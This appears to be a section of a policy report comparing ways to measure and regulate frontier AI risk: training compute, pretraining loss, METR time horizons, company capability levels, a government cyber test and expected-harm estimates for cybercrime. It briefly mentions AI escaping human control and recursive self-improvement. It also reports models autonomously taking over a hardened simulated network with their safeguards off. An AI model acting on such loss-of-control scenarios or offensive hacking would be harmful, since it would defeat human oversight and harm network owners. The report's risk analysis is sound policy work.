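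Compute can be measured well, apart from disputes over borderline cases, such as whether to include the operations an older model uses to write training data for a new one. An outside inspector can also check the company's figure against its chips, running times and electricity bills, although nobody can reliably work out the total by examining the finished model.

Compute is only weakly linked to harm, because it measures what went into a model and not what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. They can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or get more out of a finished model by running it for longer. A company could also use 10²⁶ operations to train a badly designed model that can do very little. European lawmakers allowed for this by letting the Commission apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold,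 and by letting a developer argue that its model should be exempt from them even though it is above the threshold.

Compute fails the last test, because nobody could explain to a voter, in terms of lives or money, why Europe's compute threshold should be ten times lower than California's. This matters less because both laws use compute to decide which companies must do safety work, not how dangerous a model is allowed to be. Tax inspectors similarly use turnover to choose which firms to audit, without treating it as a measure of fraud.

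Legislators may soon also regulate how companies use their compute. In November 2026 a report commissioned by California's governor called for the state to have the power to "cap" *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors without human help. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that one way to slow development would be to limit what percentage of its computing power a company may use for research and development. A citizen can understand a percentage more easily than 10²⁵, and can weigh how much computing power should go to research against how much should go to serving customers. But the percentage would be harder to verify, because an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, and a company could record research as product work.

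### Pretraining loss and the rate of progress

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If it improves to one in two, the loss falls to about 0.69. Researchers sometimes convert loss into *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In these two cases the perplexity is 4 and 2, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens, then two.

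OpenAI published data on its models' pretraining loss on 22 November 2026, in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It had tested its base models, the versions that exist before any further training, on the company's own code. METR used this data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to a model's size, data and compute, would suggest a slowdown.

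Loss is probably the most exact measurement in AI, since anyone who runs the same model on the same text should get nearly the same number. But the number depends on the text, and repetitive code is easier to predict than poetry. Officials could therefore compare two companies' models only if both were tested on the same text and neither had been trained on it. OpenAI's code is private, so outsiders cannot repeat its measurement. A regulator could solve this by running every company's base model on the same secret collection of text, provided the companies gave it access to the models.

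A lower loss usually means a more capable model, but it doesn't show which abilities have improved. A fall of 0.05 might bring slightly better grammar or the ability to find security flaws. Few citizens could say whether a loss of 0.69 is too low, and specialists couldn't either.

METR's translation, "seven times faster", is plain English that legislators can discuss. A committee can ask, for example, whether regulators could keep up with such a pace. But the phrase is easy to misread as "seven times more capable" or "seven times more dangerous", neither of which follows. In the same month, METR claimed in a heavily redacted study that AI might be accelerating AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The two figures do not conflict, because the factor of seven compares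 how fast loss fell at OpenAI in two periods, while the factor of two estimates how much AI itself is adding to the speed of work at Anthropic. A legislator who heard both in one briefing would need somebody to explain the difference.

A rule could use the rate of AI progress directly. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, suggest this for models that automate AI research, because such models could worsen many dangers without being tied to any one of them. They would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They say this threshold covers the language that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already use.

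Legislators could then debate how much faster than normal is too fast, which is a better question for a parliament than how low a loss should go. The answer would depend heavily on which years count as normal. The pace of 2026 looks extraordinary against 2022 to 2025, but it would look much closer to the trend if officials later added 2026 to the baseline. Such a rule would therefore need a fixed baseline.

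### Time horizon

METR's other well-known measure uses hours and minutes. A model's *time horizon* is how long a human expert would take to do a task that the model is expected to complete in 50% of attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

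The curve is a logistic one, which has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is 40 hours and β is 1. The model would then succeed on half of 40-hour tasks and 80% of ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. At the other end, it would still succeed on one 360-hour task in ten.

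The relevant point on the curve depends on who is using the model. A hospital that wants to rely on it needs a success rate close to 99%. A criminal who can try repeatedly may be content with 10%, so the dangerous horizon could be much longer than the published one. But repeated attempts don't always help. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

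The published values have risen fast. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. METR issued a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information for both figures, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, so any fixed limit in hours would soon cover nearly every new model.

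The measurement becomes unreliable at the task lengths that now matter. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could have said whether the model was above or below a legal limit of 24 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. METR's collection had few very long tasks, and staff had often estimated the human times for those instead of measuring them. Before the November update, METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The update uses longer tasks, which should help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

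Time horizon estimates also change when METR changes its method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the original series with new tasks and software. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, which is reassuring for researchers, but even a small revision could suddenly change a company's legal duties if those duties depended on the estimate.

METR is independent of the developers, and outsiders can check part of its work because it publishes its analysis code and data. It keeps some tasks private so that companies cannot train on them. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. A rule about which models companies may release would require the result before release.

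Readers get this metric wrong in several ways, and METR answers the commonest mistakes on its site.

- A 40-hour horizon does not mean that the model works by itself for 40 hours. The hours belong to the human expert, and models usually finish several times faster.
- It does not mean that the model can do everything a person can do in that time. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by several orders of magnitude.
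- The human in the comparison is like a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

Results on messier work show how large the gap can be. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and that its staff judged none of them useful.

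Time horizon is easy to understand but hard to debate. Everyone knows how long a week is, but no particular danger begins when a model can do a week's work, so a citizen has no reason to prefer a limit of one week to a limit of three. Time horizon is also only indirectly linked to harm. A longer horizon in software suggests that a model could carry out a longer cyberattack, but it is little evidence about the risk from biological weapons.

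### The companies' capability levels

Companies' own policies mostly use capability levels described in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of these policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The wording of these thresholds varies a good deal. The table gives the cyber thresholds from Anterola and colleagues' July 2026 comparison of three leading companies.

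| Company | What a model must do to reach the level |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
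| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold |

Anthropic's earlier policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible danger but stated that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. The company still tests for hacking ability, but no result would oblige it to add safeguards under that version.

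OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure risk in different units, even where they seem to describe the same danger. OpenAI's levels are based on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold is based on how much extra harm would follow, compared with a world without generative AI. For example, a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself would reach OpenAI's "High" level even if the developer offered it only to 50 vetted security firms. The same limited release might not reach the threshold under Google DeepMind's wording, because so few people could misuse the model. Anthropic's policy would contain no threshold to apply. A minister who asked all three companies whether the model had crossed a threshold could therefore get three different honest answers.

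When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, officials had no equivalent level at the other two companies to compare it with. Anterola and colleagues also worry that a company with a weak or vague threshold can release models sooner while claiming the same commitment to safety, which puts pressure on its competitors.

Whether a model meets these descriptions depends on how people interpret words such as "reasonably hardened", "sufficient" and "severe". Two teams could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a target was reasonably hardened. Outsiders often cannot check the conclusion, because companies rely on private tests. Citizens can still follow the general idea. A public meeting could discuss whether anyone with an account should be able to use a model that can hack well-protected systems by itself, and in that respect OpenAI's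 descriptions are much better than a number of operations. Google DeepMind's wording comes closer to describing harm but doesn't give an amount, so a citizen would first have to ask how many deaths or how much money "severe" means.

### Results of a single test

A rule could avoid these vague words by naming a test. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network. Its designers secured it and planted no deliberate way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research on the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

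The sentence "the model broke into the network every time, for $168" is far easier to understand than a capability level, and a business owner can compare the price with what a skilled attacker would charge. The result also came from a government body, not the developer. The institute said it supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which shows how a plain test can help outsiders check a company's rating.

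The conditions of the test matter as much as the result. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might have staff who notice an intruder. Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about another simulated network, in which an attack takes 32 steps. They consider such exercises the best public evidence of a model's ability to carry out long attacks, but not a direct estimate of how often criminals would succeed.

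A law could bar the general release of any model that, without safeguards, takes over this network in more than one run in ten. Officials could apply the rule without arguing about what "hardened" means, but it would soon stop being useful. The test cannot measure how close models are to succeeding while they score zero, or how much further they have gone once they all succeed. A model first took over the institute's earlier, easier network only in April. A named test written into a statute would probably be out of date before the next legislative session, so the legislature would have to let a technical body replace the test and explain each time why the new one was equally strict.

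### Harm figures written into law

Several American laws and bills define catastrophic AI risk by the amount of harm. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, used the same figures in its July text.

Of the units in which AI risk can be regulated, casualties and dollars are the easiest to argue about. A citizen can compare 50 deaths with an air crash, or ask why a disaster that hurts 49 people falls outside the definition. If lawmakers meant 50 casualties and $1 billion to be equivalent, they valued each death or serious injury at about $20 million, which a voter might reasonably think is too high or too low.

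The figures leave out probability, however. The bill refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an event without saying how likely it must be. The number 50 doesn't distinguish a one-in-ten chance of 51 deaths from a one-in-a-million chance. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case included both a death toll and a yearly probability. The American laws use their figures mainly to define which dangers companies must assess and report, so legislators have decided how bad an event must be to qualify, but not how much risk of it they accept.

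Officials can count deaths after a disaster, though lawyers would still dispute whether the model "materially" contributed. Before a disaster, a company has to rely on tests and forecasts, so a legislature that wants to act early also needs triggers other than deaths. The FRONTIER Act includes some, since three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill's text.

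The figures can also exclude harm spread across many small incidents. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime with reported losses of $16.6 billion, an average of about $19,000 each. If AI helped criminals take another $16.6 billion a year from Americans through ordinary frauds, perhaps no single case would come near the legal definition.

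Hashim and colleagues reported that a new version of the FRONTIER Act, released in November, adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. This suggests that its drafters found a list of deaths and damages too narrow. People who fear that AI will escape human control want the law to take effect well before anyone dies, and a measure of how fast AI is improving may be more useful for that than a casualty figure.

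### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal that circulated in Washington in November 2026, would replace the companies' separate levels with a single national set. It names no author or sponsor, so readers can't tell whose expertise or interests are behind it. It states that AI has "no common measuring stick". Nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, while a handful of AI developers write their own rules.

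Under the plan, the federal standards agency NIST would set AI hazard levels together with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to check that the safeguards matched the level. The plan would also impose weapons-style testing and penalties on companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work.

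Its two models are the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Category 1 is the most dangerous kind of nuclear facility, while Biosafety Level 1 is for the least dangerous laboratory work. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which an inspector can weigh, and how far the effects of an accident could spread. Biosafety levels describe sets of precautions, from ordinary laboratory hygiene at Level 1 to sealed suits or cabinets at Level 4. Experts choose the level by judging how a microbe spreads, how badly it harms people and what work the laboratory will do with it.

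The proposal does not specify what officials would measure to place an AI model on its scale. They would have to use one of the other units, perhaps hacking tests for cyberattacks and a judgment about likely deaths for biological weapons. A common scale can make companies' results comparable, but any weakness in the underlying unit carries over to it. The schedule is also a problem, because if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will more than triple in the six months that the agencies have to write the levels.

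### What ordered levels can and cannot tell a reader

Levels such as 1 to 4 form an *ordinal scale*, which ranks things without measuring the distance between them. A model at Level 3 might be expected to kill twice as many people as one at Level 2, or a thousand times as many. Readers therefore cannot add or average levels, or work out whether ten Level 2 models are together more dangerous than one Level 3 model. They also cannot assume that Level 3 for hacking is as bad as Level 3 for biological weapons, unless the agencies have tied both to the same amount of harm.

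A level also doesn't show how close a model is to the next level. In OpenAI's biology tests, counting refusals as correct answers moved Astra from below a threshold to above it. A minister who saw only the level would not know how close the decision was, which is a good reason to publish the measurement alongside it.

The EU already has some experience with ordered levels. Alongside its compute threshold for general-purpose models, the AI Act sorts AI systems by their use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes three levels. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, puts requirements on those with high risk and leaves those with minimal risk alone. A company that knows its system's level knows its duties, but the level depends on the system's purpose as well as its danger. For example, the Act generally bans systems that infer workers'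 emotions but permits them for medical or safety reasons, because lawmakers judged that these purposes could justify the intrusion.

Even the order of the levels can be disputed. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for combining them. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people could therefore rank above or below a one-in-ten chance of killing one person. If officials multiply probability by deaths, the second is worse, with 0.1 expected deaths against 0.001. If they look at severity first, as Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies, the first is worse. The agencies in Washington would have to choose a method before they could number their levels. They would at least make that choice themselves, whereas the EU lets companies assess whether some of their own systems pose a significant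 risk, which gives the companies a reason to choose a low level.

Levels are good at connecting danger to precautions. Someone who lives near a laboratory may know nothing about how a virus spreads, but can still ask whether a Level 4 laboratory belongs in a city and what happens if its air filters fail. Similarly, with a good AI scale, a legislator could ask whether a Level 3 model should be open to anyone with an account, or whether developers should ever let people download one. The public can discuss these safeguards without agreeing on a number for the risk.

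### Comparing the candidates

The units of AI risk that are easiest to measure tend to be the hardest for non-specialists to debate. Compute and loss are precise, but only a specialist could connect them to anything a voter cares about. Deaths and damage matter to everyone, but nobody can measure them before they happen. *Expected harm* is an attempt to link measurable quantities to these outcomes. It multiplies the number of harmful attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm per success, but most of these inputs are estimates.

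A law can combine several units. It could use compute to decide which companies it covers, a regularly updated set of tests to trigger safeguards, and deaths or damage to define the harm the safeguards are meant to prevent. Legislators would then have to ask for an explanation of how these units connect, for example why a model that fails to break into a certain network is unlikely to contribute to a billion-dollar attack. Without that explanation, the public would not learn what danger it was accepting, even if a company met every numerical requirement.

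| Unit | Do different teams get the same answer? | Does it track harm? | Can outsiders check it? | Can citizens say how much is too much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Nearly always | Weakly | Yes, with company records | No |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, on the same text | Weakly | Only with access to base models | No, though they can debate a rate of progress |
| Time horizon | Only within wide margins | Indirectly | Partly, since some tasks are private | They understand the unit but have no basis for a limit |
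| Company capability levels | Not always, because key words are vague | Partly, depending on the company's wording | Often not | In general terms |
| Result of a named test | Yes, if they use the same setup | Partly, if the test is realistic | Yes, with access to the model | Partly, if someone explains the conditions |
| Harm figures in law | Mostly, but only after an incident | Yes, for large single incidents | Mostly after an incident | Yes, if the law also states a probability |
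| Expected harm | Often not, because inputs are estimates | Yes, if the estimates are sound | Only if the company shows its assumptions | Yes |
| Common hazard levels | Depends on the unit behind the level | Depends on the unit behind the level | Yes, if examiners have full access | They can debate the safeguards but not the amount of risk |

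## How is expected harm worked out, and how far can the figure be trusted?

Expected harm is a long-run average. If criminals have a one-in-ten chance each year of using a model to cause $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year, although no actual year would bring that amount.

Koessler and colleagues favour limits stated as likely harm for several reasons. Such a limit concerns what happens to people, whereas a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. It also expresses different dangers in the same unit. A company with separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology might accept ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other without noticing. A company that sets its limit before estimating the harm will find it harder to justify whatever estimate it gets. And lawmakers who limit harm don't have to prescribe safeguards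 that may soon be out of date.

They would still not base a decision on the estimate alone. There is little data from past incidents, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about attackers and society's weak points. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and uncertain inputs make that easy. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, so that it is harder for anyone to manipulate the total.

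In their scheme, a company whose estimate is above the limit might have to tell its board or regulator, or run more tests, instead of having the release blocked automatically. It could also keep a capability threshold unchanged despite a high risk estimate if it had good reasons to think the estimate was unreliable. This exception is generous, because with today's methods a company could nearly always find such a reason.

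### Working out the added harm

Anterola and colleagues use a simple formula for each route to harm, such as email fraud or an attack on a power grid:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm per success. They calculate this with and without AI, subtract one result from the other, and add up the differences for all the routes.

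Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100 million |
| With AI | 1,500 | 3% | $5 million | $225 million |

The added harm is $125 million a year. Of this, $50 million comes from 500 extra attempts at the old success rate, and $50 million comes from the higher success rate on the original 1,000 attempts. The remaining $25 million comes from the higher success rate on the extra attempts.

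The added harm would be $200 million if the success rate with AI were 4% instead of 3%, and $50 million if it stayed at 2%. An error of one percentage point in this one input therefore changes the estimate by 60% in either direction.

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by an exposure figure that reflects how the company releases the model, since more criminals can use a model that anyone may download than one offered only to vetted customers. The figure is 1 when the public can use the model through the company's own servers. In the invented example, a figure of 0.1 for vetted customers would cut the added harm from $125 million to $12.5 million, and a figure of 2 for a downloadable model would raise it to $250 million.

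Expected harm should be stated as an amount, not only as a percentage increase. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### An estimate for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that real cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced that estimate in 2026 from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. The estimate includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

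The paper divides the $500 billion among ten routes, from mass phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) to attacks on national infrastructure. The researchers chose placeholder values for each route so that the routes add up to the total. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which makes $80 billion.

Their reference model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assume that a model this capable would add 20% to the number of phishing attempts, and that 12% of the added attempts would succeed. With 16 million added attempts and $10,000 of harm from each success, the expected harm from phishing is $19.2 billion. The total for all ten routes is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model.

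Only two of the ten routes, both involving skilled attacks on large companies, have a success rate based on a test of the model. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten runs, so the researchers set the rate at 60%. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions. The last two rows come from rerunning the paper's calculation with different inputs.

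| Assumption | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate, with public access | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime now costs $100 billion a year | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime now costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion |
| AI helps defenders prevent half of the added harm from less skilled crime | $43.1 billion |
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use the model | $0.32 billion |
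| The model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |
| The model completes the simulated attack every time | $79.9 billion |
| Existing attackers on the six less advanced routes become as successful as the added attempts | About $164 billion |

The test result has little effect on the estimate of expected harm. About 73% of the central estimate comes from less skilled crimes such as phishing and email fraud, where the researchers assumed AI's effect rather than measuring it. A model that failed every run of the simulated attack would therefore still be estimated to add almost $50 billion in harm.

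The last row shows a larger problem. The $67.9 billion covers only additional attempts, so it leaves out any improvement among criminals who were already active. That improvement accounted for $50 million of the $125 million in the invented example. Here, including it could more than double the total.

The 60% success rate is also in doubt. The paper breaks the same kind of attack into steps and gives each step that could fail a success rate between 50% and 90%. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of only 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues took the step rates from a study of a different attack, and they report the sevenfold gap as an open question. The 8.4% figure is also far below the 50% success rate they assume for skilled attackers without AI, so the inputs are hard to reconcile.

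The only strong claim drawn from the calculation is that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of harm a year across the whole range of baseline estimates. Even with the lowest baseline, the assumptions about extra attempts would have to be nearly 14 times too high for the result to fall below $1 billion. That margin is comfortable, but the figures behind it are guesses. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's law, which applies it to single incidents, not yearly totals.

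The result for vetted customers is much weaker. To get expected harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under public release. Depending on the baseline, that requirement could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 7%. Nobody has measured whether identity checks and monitoring achieve this, and the researchers treat the percentage as a target for auditors.

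Their proposed rule would require a company to add safeguards once its model completed the simulated attack at a rate clearly above zero, in a test with fixed software and computing power. The rule uses this rate rather than the dollar figure, which fits the advice of Koessler and colleagues to rely mainly on capability thresholds.

### Turning test scores into probabilities

Researchers could replace many of these placeholders with structured expert judgments. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for doing so.

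1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. Their categories for cybercrime allowed 560 combinations, so they kept those that were plausible, common in the past or likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.
3. Estimate these factors without AI, using crime statistics and incident reports.
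4. Choose a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that is relevant to each factor, and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation.

The fifth step links a test score to events in the real world. The researchers might ask experts how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular coding task is the hardest that its AI model can reliably solve. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them.

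In the sixth step, called a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer picks one value for each factor from the ranges an expert gave, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The researchers can use the resulting spread of possible totals to estimate, for example, the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

Using ranges can also change the average. Suppose the number of attempts with AI in the invented example could be anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000, with 1,500 the most likely. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

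(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Here the mean is 2,000. With a 3% success rate and $5 million of harm per success, expected harm is $300 million, while using the best guess instead of the mean gives $225 million. Multiplying everyone's best guesses can therefore understate the harm when the uncertainty is mostly on the high side.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one scenario, in which criminals lock the files of a small or medium-sized business and demand a ransom. That scenario alone required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with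 different backgrounds, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised expected damage. The increase would be much larger if AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and gave narrower ranges, especially for very capable AI. Readers could easily mistake those narrower ranges for better knowledge.

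These results are already dated. The best model in the study had solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the study's two benchmarks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% and rejected Cybench as a measure because it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The study's scenario for future AI is therefore probably closer to the present than its scenario for "current" AI. The study's researchers advised against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

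This method depends heavily on the quality of the human review. To test it, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and covered cybercrime, where estimates can be compared with real attacks.

### Biological weapons and automated research

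There is no such record for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues would use the same formula, counting casualties instead of dollars, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody has observed how many attempts are normal, how often they succeed or how many people they typically kill. Experts can give their opinions, but there are no data to check them against.

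The available tests also fall short because they mostly measure what a model knows, while an attacker would also need materials and practical laboratory skill. An attack fails if any essential stage fails, so excellent advice on planning may add little risk while the practical stages remain hard. The researchers warn that automated laboratories and specialised design software may be making those stages easier.

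They decided not to give a figure and instead listed the evidence they would need to estimate one. The missing figure does not mean that the risk is low. The list is more useful than a guess because a government could pay for the missing studies.

For AI that automates AI research, the researchers propose a threshold based on the rate of progress instead of a harm figure. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. The researchers derived this threshold from two companies' policies. Anthropic's policy refers to twice the normal rate over a year, and OpenAI's refers to five times the normal rate for "several months". Twice the normal rate for a year gives 12 months of extra progress, as does five times the normal rate for three months.

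By one calculation, based on a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models improved about 2.7 times faster between November 2025 and April 2026 than the earlier trend, which is below the threshold. METR's sevenfold figure for OpenAI is based on pretraining loss instead, so whether a company has crossed the threshold could depend on the measure used. The threshold also doesn't indicate how much harm the faster progress would do.

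### The charge of false precision

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Participants doubted that more detailed calculations were worthwhile with such poor data. The extra detail could create "a false sense of accuracy" while making the result depend heavily on weak assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that the factors vary independently. A calculation with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and most current models leave out all of these relationships. Suppose AI is equally likely to lead to 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate or 2,000 attempts with a 4% success rate. The two cases would produce 20 and 80 successful attacks, an average of 50. Multiplying the average number of attempts (1,500) by the average success rate (3%) gives only 45. Murray and colleagues acknowledge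 that they do not model the link between attempts and success rate, although criminals would probably make more attempts if they expected to succeed more often.

The usual way to check a risk estimate is to compare it with events. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the AI catastrophes that matter most have not happened. It is also unclear whether the estimates are too low or too high. They may be too low because researchers can model only some of the possible attacks, and Murray and colleagues admit that their method probably understates rare disasters. Anterola and colleagues may overstate the total because they leave out AI's help to defenders.

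Supporters of numerical estimates reply that explicit assumptions can be disputed one by one. If the 3% success rate in the invented example is changed to 2.5%, anyone can work out that the added harm falls from $125 million to $87.5 million. No such calculation is possible with the claim that AI gives criminals "significant" help. Numerical predictions can also be checked against events. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the people who built it have to explain why. Murray and colleagues expect one of their ransomware scenarios to produce an increase in attacks, which security firms could detect.

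The faults in the $67.9 billion estimate support this reply, since readers can find them only because Anterola and colleagues published all their inputs. But the reply applies only to the full calculation. A minister who receives only the total has nothing specific to dispute, and the nuclear industry's Reactor Safety Study showed how misleading a summary can be when it hides uncertainty.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two teams' estimates of total damage might differ tenfold, but both teams might find that vetting customers prevents more harm than filtering their requests. That agreement may be more useful for a decision than either total. Estimates can also be given in broad bands. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of Britain's National Risk Register, which compares threats from pandemics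 to cyberattacks by placing them in categories of likelihood and impact. For a cybercrime baseline with a tenfold range, a band is more suitable than a total stated to the nearest $100 million.

### What a legislator can infer

A legislator could reasonably conclude from the cybercrime estimate that how a company releases a model may matter as much as how capable the model is, and ask for evidence that the company's access controls work. The estimate is not a forecast that criminals will steal an extra $67.9 billion next year. It also cannot show whether the company should release the model, because it leaves out the model's benefits.

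An average also doesn't show how large individual events are. In the invented example, the added $125 million represents 25 more attacks costing $5 million each. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $125 billion disaster has the same expected harm, but a government would prepare for it very differently. Koessler and colleagues found that when regulators in other industries set limits on deaths, they more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single average. An AI estimate should likewise give the chance of very large losses separately.

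A summary of the cybercrime estimate might read: "Public access to this model could add $14 billion to $136 billion a year to global cybercrime losses, mostly through small frauds. This range reflects only our uncertainty about current losses. We assumed, without measuring it, that AI would increase attempts by 2% to 20%, depending on the crime. We did not count how AI might make existing criminals more successful or help defenders." A legislator could read this in under a minute and would know which assumptions to ask about.

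The full document should state where each input came from, how much the total changes when that input changes, and what observation would show the estimate to be wrong. It should also have an expiry date, because models and defences change. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes software that would keep updating its estimate of a system's risk while people use the system. The paper also defines risk as expected harm, but somebody would still have to decide how to measure the harm and how much to allow.

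## Who should decide how much AI risk is acceptable, and can citizens deliberate about it?

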